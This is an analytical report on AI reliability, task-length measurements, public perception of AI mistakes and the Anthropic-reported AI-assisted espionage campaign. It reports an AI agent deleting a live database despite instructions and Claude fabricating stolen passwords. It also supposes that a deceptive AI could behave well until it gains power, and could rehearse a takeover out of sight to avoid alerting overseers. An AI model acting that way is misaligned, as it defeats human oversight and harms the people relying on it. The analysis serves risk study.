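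### The evidence from office work

Witkin's mid-2026 essay lists ten recent tests of realistic work. In one, which simulates customer support at a bank with 698 internal documents to consult, GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of the tasks. In another, Claude Fable 5 succeeded at 3% of the long projects designed by industry experts. In a third, a coding tool running Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 72.6% of tasks, but secure code for only 29%. In a fourth, models completed roughly 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4–24% when they had to notice that something was missing and ask about it.

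Witkin also expects unreliability to last. The computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, has grown about 10,000-fold since 2022, yet models are still unreliable. The largest recent gains came from training on tasks with checkable answers, which most office work lacks. Witkin admits there is little evidence about how reliability will change, so this forecast is less secure than the claim about existing models.

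The most detailed measurements come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- **Robustness** is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user words a request differently.
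- **Predictability** is whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety** is how rarely the model breaks rules, such as those protecting personal data, and how little harm results when it does.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two existing benchmarks. One has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. The other simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail at random.

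Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Models' stated confidence had become more accurate, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Even so, Witkin points out that GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.

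These results support Witkin's claim about office work better than the claim about danger, because of how the team measured consistency. For a task that a model completes with success rate p, the score for consistent outcomes is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model that always succeeds at a task gets a reliability score of 1, and so does a model that always fails. If a newer model succeeds 50% of the time at a task its predecessor always failed, the score falls from 1 to 0 even though the newer model is more capable. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate reliability from accuracy. Reliability scores can therefore stay flat while models become able to do a growing number of dangerous tasks. Whether a model can complete a long series of steps depends on how often it succeeds at each one, and that success rate did improve.

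The team also answers the objection that a sufficiently capable model would automatically be reliable. They agree that a model that is never wrong would be reliable, but current models are far from that. At equal accuracy, companies can work around a model much more easily if it always fails the same tasks than if it fails unpredictably.

### AI as normal technology

Two members of that team, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give another reason why unreliable systems might not get the chance to cause a catastrophe. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and expect its effects to take decades. They point to a recurring "capability-reliability gap". Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because errors on real roads are dangerous and developers could not let the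 cars learn from millions of crashes.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations will give a system important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of anything important. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI acts against its users' intentions on a huge scale. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative" because the true risk may be zero and research could help settle whether it is.

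This protection works only if organizations wait for reliable performance, and if good behaviour in minor jobs predicts good behaviour in major ones. A system could behave well only until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings to detect it.

Criminals can use a model that hasn't passed a trial period. Narayanan and Kapoor do not count on unreliability to stop them. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they recommend filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

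### Chains, retries and repeated attempts

Witkin's argument depends on errors accumulating over a long chain of actions. If a model succeeds at each step 99% of the time and any failure ruins the whole task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000.

The result changes a lot if the model can detect a failed step and try again. If it retries once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, a step fails for good only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in 10,000.

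| At 99% success per attempt | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 37% | 0.004% |
| Model notices half its failures and retries once | 60% | 0.6% |
| Model notices every failure and retries once | 99% | 90% |

The middle row shows how much success depends on the model noticing its failures. Even rare unnoticed failures soon ruin a long chain. So do noticed ones if half the retries fail for the same reason as the first attempt. In long chains, a model's ability to recover therefore matters more than how often it fails.

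Other harms need only one success. Researchers use two measures to distinguish these situations. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For independent attempts at a task with success rate p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With an 80% success rate, the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts (pass@4) is 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 41%. A company that wants every customer to get the right refund cares about pass^4. A burglar who can keep trying door handles all night needs only one success, and even at a 5% success rate, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one.

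Real attempts are often not independent in this way, because some tasks suit a model and others defeat it every time. In the bank test that Witkin cites, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of about 37%. If every task had that same chance, it would complete a task four times in a row less than 2% of the time. The actual figure was about 21%, so its successes were concentrated on certain tasks. (In a test of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro has a success rate of 78% and a pass^5 of 29%. That is almost exactly 0.78^5, so somebody may have calculated it from the average instead of measuring it.)

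The same problem affects the attacker's 92%. The 5% success rate may mean that one company in 20 has a weakness the model always finds, while the other 19 are safe from it. Fifty attempts on one company would then have the same 5% chance of getting in as a single attempt. But an attacker who tried 50 different companies once each would still have a 92% chance of getting into at least one. Unreliability therefore protects a particular company better than it protects companies as a group.

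### What a failure costs

Whether errors make a model less dangerous depends on what happens after one. The threat models fall roughly into four kinds:

| What a failure costs | Example | Do errors lower the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Very little, and one success is enough | Searching software for a flaw to exploit | Only slightly |
| It alerts the defenders | Moving through a network that people are watching | Yes, often a lot |
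| The user cannot recognize it, and acts on it | A novice following laboratory advice | Yes, unless something reveals the error |
| The failure is itself the harm | An AI agent deleting a company's data | No, they increase it |

When a failed attempt costs an attacker little, an AI's errors mostly raise the cost of each success. An attacker who pays $50 for an attempt that works 5% of the time will spend about $1,000 per success, if the attempts are independent. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked, but this is often easy in computer security.

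Errors reduce the danger far more when they alert somebody. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, and otherwise nothing happens. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the alarm is only 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%. Defenders can lower that chance by detecting more failures. But an attacker who repeats this against ten similar companies has an 89% chance of getting into at least one, provided the companies don't warn each other.

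A user who cannot recognize a wrong answer gains little from extra attempts. If a novice needs 20 pieces of advice from a model and each is right 90% of the time, the chance that all are right is 12%. Asking again helps if the errors are random, because the most frequent answer is then probably correct, but it doesn't help if the model repeats the same mistake. A failed experiment may eventually reveal an error, but only after weeks of work. This protection could weaken if models get better at indicating when they are unsure. Rabanser and colleagues found that stated confidence has become more accurate, but on their research tasks the models did not get noticeably better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

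In the last kind of threat, the danger comes from unreliability itself. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit AI coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A given error rate does more harm as people use more of these systems. At 99.9% reliability, a million actions a day still produce a thousand mistakes.

People can make an unreliable model more dangerous by checking its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own, because a person catches the assistant's mistakes. They had legitimate businesses in mind, but a skilled criminal can catch a model's mistakes too. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, for example, the attackers got into some organizations even though some of the findings the model reported were false.

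Witkin's takeover belongs mainly in the second row of the table. An AI that visibly failed to seize power would presumably alert people who could shut it down, so errors would reduce the danger. But not every step of a takeover needs to be visible. An AI could practise an attack on its own copy of a program, where failures would have almost no consequences, and use it on a real target only once it worked. The steps that must succeed at the first attempt may therefore be only a small part of the total.

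### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how AI models' success rates change as tasks get longer, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

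A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because the test tasks are tidier than most real work. They come with complete instructions, and a program can check the results.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the leading models on September 1 could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours with 80% success.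 That figure comes from converting scores on other tests into METR's units, so it is less direct than a measurement.

All these numbers are uncertain, especially for long tasks. When METR announced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more certain than any one horizon.

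The trend counts against the view that capability is growing while reliability stands still. A longer horizon means a higher success rate on tasks of any given length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which determine whether a model can get through a long chain of steps. Witkin could reply that the models have improved in these ways only on tidy tasks.

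### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why models fail at longer tasks, which is that they run the same risk of failure in every minute of the work, measured in human time. Success rates then decline as a radioactive substance decays:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

This makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If a model had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours and its 99% horizon about 35 minutes. The model would have practically no chance of completing a year-long project of 2,000 hours.

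Ord's formula therefore supports Witkin's view of current models, but that may soon change. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 to 2,000 hours in about 20 months, and models would then complete half of the projects of that length. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that far.

Later data do not fit a constant risk very well. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and 40 minutes from the same 50% horizon. The estimates were rough. METR (2026) later corrected an error that had raised recent 50% horizons by as much as a quarter, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. But even a 50% horizon of 12 hours would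 imply an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours under Ord's formula.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. This also departs from the formula. Under a constant risk, a model that completes half the 30-minute tasks should complete about 95% of the 2-minute ones.

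A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it could do some tasks and not others, rather than running the same risk of failure on every task.

This affects Witkin's argument in two ways. Models are less reliable on short tasks than Ord's formula predicts, but they may be much more reliable than it predicts on very long ones. Ord's formula gives Opus 4.6 a 0.1% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. Extending a curve of METR's type through the two February estimates gives about 23%. METR could not check which percentage was closer because its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

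### What newer results mean for the argument

Witkin's claim about office work has held up fairly well since mid-2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of using a computer, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7% but still leaves plenty of failures.

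Models also still struggle with judgment. When METR asked some to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

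The gap between tests and real work can be very large. Naam compares the 26.7-hour estimate with figures from OpenAI and Google on research tasks inside the companies. The ratios he gives imply that their models could handle real tasks of only about 12 and 9 minutes at 80% success. Part of the difference may come from how the companies chose and counted tasks, and Naam discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. But if a takeover required the untidy work done inside a company, the shorter horizons would be the better guide, and they support Witkin.

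Breaking into computers is much more like METR's tests, because the model can check whether an attempt has worked. GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee, yet it got into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run it completed. A model can therefore have this dangerous capability without being reliable at office work. This result does not refute Witkin's argument, which concerns takeovers, but extending that argument to cyberattacks would be a mistake.

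Unreliable models may also help to build more reliable ones, because much AI research tolerates failure. A company can run a hundred experiments, discard the 95 that fail and put the other five into its next model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

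## What mistakes do to public perception of risk

There is little evidence that vivid AI mistakes mainly reassure people. Someone who sees a chatbot fail to count apples might stop taking AI's dangers seriously, but the same mistake could also alarm them.

### Two paths from a mistake to a fear

A mistake can make AI seem too stupid to be dangerous, so that people worry less about misuse or loss of control. It can also make AI seem too unreliable to be safe, so that they worry more about accidents. The same person can have both reactions. Suppose a woman rates her fear of misuse and her fear of accidents at 5 out of 10 each. After she sees a chatbot cite a law that doesn't exist, her fear of misuse falls to 3 and her fear of accidents rises to 7. A pollster who asks her only how risky AI is might record no change, because the two changes could offset each other.

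How a mistake affects perceived risk probably depends on the kind of mistake. Miscounting apples suggests that an AI is weak, while deleting a company's database against instructions suggests that an AI agent's owners cannot control it, which could increase fear of a takeover as well as fear of accidents.

### Availability and signal events

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one early study, Americans thought that accidents, which make the news more often than deaths from disease do, killed about as many people as disease. Disease killed about 15 times as many.

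Many chatbot users can remember a wrong answer, but hardly anyone can remember a chatbot helping to make a biological weapon. By the availability heuristic, mistakes should therefore make AI accidents seem more likely. The heuristic is less useful for predicting how people will judge catastrophes, except that they may find them hard to imagine.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that the public's reaction to an accident depends on what the accident seems to signal, as well as how many people it kills. A train crash can kill many people without changing public opinion of trains, because people feel they understand them. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it did enormous damage to the nuclear industry because people took it as a warning of worse to come. AI is new and poorly understood, as nuclear power was then, so a small failure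 could have a similar effect.

Slovic later argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He asked students how various news stories about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, and bad news generally had a much stronger effect than good news. These results concern trust in the people who run a technology, so an absurd mistake could make AI seem weaker and its developers more careless at the same time. Algorithmic transference could then spread the damage to other companies' systems.

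### Glue on pizza and a chatbot in love

In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce so the cheese would stick. The advice apparently came from an old joke on Reddit. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press worried about people relying on the summaries. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who had received a summary falsely claiming that Barack Obama was a Muslim, called the feature irresponsible and wanted Google to take it offline. The linguist Emily Bender worried about people who ask an urgent question and act on the first answer they see. Neither treated the mistakes as a reason to fear AI less, though they had little reason to discuss catastrophes in an article about a search product.

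IBM described sceptics who saw the car wash answers as confirmation of AI's limits. Their reaction came closer to reassurance, but they were still judging AI's ability rather than its danger.

A stranger failure had the opposite effect on the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose took the conversation as a signal in Slovic's sense. He wrote that he no longer considered factual errors the biggest problem with such models, and worried instead that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things.

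### What people worry about when AI fails

The public may react differently from columnists and experts. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios, many of them based on real incidents. About half read only what someone was using Waso for and had to think of something that could go wrong. The others also read what had gone wrong. Everyone then described a possible consequence and rated how likely it was.

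When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned invented facts. Few mentioned malicious use. Li and colleagues suggest that people mostly notice the failures they have experienced. They also acknowledge that most scenarios cast the participant as Waso's user, which may have discouraged people from thinking of users as a source of harm.

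In one scenario, the chatbot Waso makes the kind of mistake that people share. It tells someone preparing a trivia night that no African countries begin with K. Participants mostly worried that the answer would spread false beliefs and that people would lose trust in Waso. In another scenario, Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with a nut allergy, and participants worried about physical injury. Li and colleagues class both mistakes as failures of common sense, so the danger people saw depended more on the situation than on the type of mistake.

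These answers fit the second path but are weak evidence against the first. Only about 20 people read each version of a scenario, and they were asked for a bad consequence, so their answers could not show whether anyone felt reassured.

The participants who did not use generative AI, about 6.5% of the sample, provide a better clue. Most of them had a low opinion of both its capabilities and its impact, while most users had a high opinion of both. If people feared AI in proportion to how powerful they thought it was, the non-users should have been the least worried. However, they were also more likely to object to how companies collect and use data, which people can do regardless of how capable they think the models are.

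Unreliability was also the most common worry in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 users of the company's Claude models in 159 countries. Claude then sorted their worries into categories, and one person's worries could fall into several.

| Worry | Share of people who raised it |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
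| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Existential risk, including uncontrollable AI | 6.7% |

In a separate analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic found that 37% of people discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and that 79% of those had experienced it first-hand. The availability heuristic predicts this, but people may also worry about unreliability simply because they often encounter it, which would be reasonable.

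People may have mentioned malicious use and existential risk less often without considering them unlikely, because an open question records only what comes to mind. The interviewer had also just asked what they wanted from AI, which probably made them think of ways it could fall short. All the participants used Claude, so the sample left out people who avoid AI out of fear. Concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of people's general attitude to AI, although it was not the most common worry.

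### Whether the public underestimates AI

Many Americans have seen AI make mistakes, and many consider it a serious risk. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Just over half (53.3%) had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74.4% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Yet 48.6% rated AI's risk to society at one of the two highest of five levels. Only 24.1% rated the risk to themselves that high.

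This makes it hard to believe that mistakes have reassured the public in general. Eom and colleagues do not report whether people who had seen wrong answers rated the risk higher or lower than everyone else, so mistakes could still have reassured some people.

Many of the public's fears are also based on the assumption that AI is powerful. In a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. People who fear widespread job losses presumably expect AI to be able to do much of the work, although employers sometimes replace workers with software that does the job badly. Pew Research Center surveys, which Eileen Yam of Pew discussed in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, similarly found that the public is willing to use AI for daily chores but increasingly afraid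 that nobody can control it.

The most direct comparison of the public with people who build AI is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for its future. By 2030, 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. Over half of the employees expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

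If mistakes had made the public badly underestimate AI, the two groups should have disagreed about its present abilities too. But their agreement doesn't prove that either group is right, and employees of an AI company have reasons to be optimistic about its products. The study was about work and the economy, so it doesn't rule out that the public underestimates a dangerous capability such as hacking.

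Mistakes might affect people's forecasts of AI more than their judgments of what it can do now. Someone who keeps seeing chatbots miscount letters may conclude that progress is slow. Sacher and colleagues think US adults and Anthropic's employees differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's employees. The public may therefore expect less of AI because they have seen fewer striking successes, even if they have seen no more mistakes.

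Expecting less of AI does not seem to make people worry less about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the public expected much slower adoption than AI experts did. Yet 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts.

### Distrust without a mistake

People can also distrust AI when they read only about its successes. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, randomly assigned 1,491 US adults to read about advances in either AI or other science, in three short texts on language, medicine and dating. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted the advance and how afraid or excited it made them feel.

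Readers trusted the AI advances less in all three fields, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating. In language, where the AI text described the abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, differences in fear statistically accounted for about 16% of the gap. Some readers apparently found a capable AI frightening even though the text did not show it failing.

The choice of texts may explain much of the gap. In dating, the AI group read about romance with chatbots, while the science group read about brain chemistry and love. People may distrust a chatbot girlfriend more than a finding about hormones for reasons that have little to do with AI in general. The gap was smallest in medicine, where the texts were better matched. One described software that detects cervical cancer, and the other described a possible treatment for ovarian cancer. Nobody rated the advances without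 reading a text, so the experiment cannot show whether news about AI lowers trust or trust was already low.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people AI mistakes and then measured how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Studies of mistakes usually measure reliance instead. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), for example, participants were more willing to reuse a chatbot after an ordinary factual error than after an invented fact or a biased answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that when people had just received AI advice that contradicted an opinion they were very confident in, and had barely changed their minds, they followed the next piece of advice to any degree in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how readily each participant usually changed their mind, the difference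 shrank to less than one percentage point and could easily have been chance.

The closest study of beliefs about catastrophe looked at arguments rather than AI mistakes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after an hour-long Harvard event about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if its developers proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change theirs. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

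The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the speaker, Soares, had co-written the book. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted. Still, the result suggests that newcomers' beliefs about catastrophe can change within an hour, so a vivid mistake might change them too.

To test how mistakes affect perceived risk, researchers could randomly assign people to see an absurd AI mistake, a dull one with the same practical consequences, an impressive success, or nothing about AI. They would then need to ask separately what AI can do at its best, how dependable it is, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe through misuse, loss of control or accident. If mistakes reassure people, those who saw one should give lower estimates for misuse and loss of control than those who saw nothing about AI. Comparing the two kinds of mistake would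 show whether absurdity itself makes a difference.

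## Expert judgments compared with later results

Many experts doubted a company's report that AI had carried out most of a cyber-espionage campaign. In biology, experts underestimated how soon AI would match leading virologists on a hard test, but later overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

### A hacking campaign with invented passwords

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude, against about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, which Anthropic put at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

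Claude also invented results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its findings. This is a vivid mistake because a human hacker would hardly make up a stolen password. Anthropic called these false results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much the campaign's success depended on that work. An apprentice may put in 90% of the hours on a job that would fail without the supervisor's checks, so the figure does not show that Claude could have run the campaign alone. Claude also invented passwords, but that does not mean it contributed little.

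### Why critics doubted the report

Some critics pointed to the invented results. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, argued that attackers still struggle to link the stages of a complex attack without human checks. She thought errors such as invented passwords suggested advanced automation rather than true autonomy. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, told Information Age that his attempt to replicate the attack failed because of a bug, which he thought a language model had probably introduced. But Anthropic had published few technical details, so his failed attempt was weak evidence about the original attack.

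Seun Ajao, who teaches data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the same errors made the story more believable. He suspected that Anthropic had overstated Claude's autonomy, but listed the need to correct invented findings among the details that "ring true". A company that made up a story to advertise its model would have had little reason to include such details. A month earlier, according to The Stack, the security firm Volexity had concluded that another group of hackers was using language models, partly because of the group's "nonsensical decisions".

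The Stack also brought up a mistake from 2024, when Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of information security, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with very simple prompts. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in Clinton's example the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and its fix. That was a good reason to read Anthropic's next hacking claim carefully, but weaker evidence of what its newer models could do.

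Other critics objected to the lack of technical evidence. Reports on cyberattacks normally list traces the attackers left, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organizations can search their networks for them. Anthropic's report listed none. A consultant known as Kostas T rated it "90% Flex 10% Value", and a specialist known as djnn complained that outsiders could verify little of it. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the security company Intel 471, wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets, although he accepted that AI would let attackers work on a larger scale.

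Anthropic's correction the next day gave these critics some support. Its summary had said Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, and the company changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Readers could have noticed the error by comparing the summary with the full report, which gives the lower rate, but the report does not include records that would let outsiders check either figure.

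Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the US senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that try to turn regulation to their own advantage. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic would benefit from rules that hurt free competitors, but Meta also had an interest because it was giving its own models away.

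A few experts found the attack ordinary. Jonathan Allon of the security company Palo Alto Networks called it a "bog standard attack" of a type he and his colleagues saw every day. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial, but thought that people who dismissed them for this reason were missing the point. He was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them by itself.

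### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

For most of the following year, the sceptics could point out that no wave of attacks had arrived. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By late September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

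On November 3 Richard Horne, head of the UK's cyber defence agency, the NCSC, warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents might come within months. He was concerned that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale, though he did not expect AI to invent new kinds of attack. Experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws companies were finding, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

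Three weeks later, the agency's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with victims in several sectors, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI had made attackers faster and more persistent, let them work on a larger scale and lowered their costs. They were combining software designed for legitimate security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. But they were not exploiting new types of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

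The two November accounts are not fully consistent, since the rise had supposedly begun two months before the second account. Victims may have taken weeks to notice and report attacks. The agency may also have become better at recognizing when attackers use AI, in which case the true increase was smaller than it looked. But lower costs would give attackers a good reason to attack more often, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

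### Which criticisms held up

The complaint about missing evidence has held up best. The attacks of 2026 make it more believable that hackers could do what Anthropic described, but they cannot confirm that Claude did 80–90% of the work in one campaign in 2025. Anthropic's own claim is still the only evidence for that figure.

Allon was right that the methods were ordinary, and the NCSC said the same about the 2026 attacks. But ordinary attacks do more damage when they become cheaper. An attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts instead of 50 will have about 20 times as many victims if the success rate stays the same.

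Mitrokotsa was probably right that the campaign needed people to check Claude's work, since Anthropic had said the same. But this was a poor reason to expect little harm. People usually find out that a password is invented when they try it, and the attackers got into several organizations despite such errors. The need for human checking may not have lasted long either, because by December 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help, though the network had no active defenders.

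LeCun's accusation is harder to judge, because later attacks don't show why Anthropic published its report. However, the NCSC also found that AI was helping attackers. As a security agency, it has its own reasons to draw attention to threats, but it sells no AI models and does not share Anthropic's commercial interest in restricting open ones. Distrust of Anthropic was a good reason to want independent evidence, but not to conclude that the threat was imaginary.

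Anthropic was only partly right. It correctly predicted that many more attackers would use such techniques, but it also declared in November 2025 that cybersecurity had already changed fundamentally, about ten months before the rise that the NCSC reported. Arash Shaghaghi of the University of New South Wales was more accurate at the time. He told Information Age that AI hacking had not reached a turning point, but that AI was dramatically speeding up and enlarging the work of human attackers. A year later, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly described AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

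### A virology test that models passed early

The judgments about biology included numerical forecasts, which makes them easier to check. Several concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment or what to do next. SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing pandemics, developed the test and describes the process in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions left, 221 included an image.

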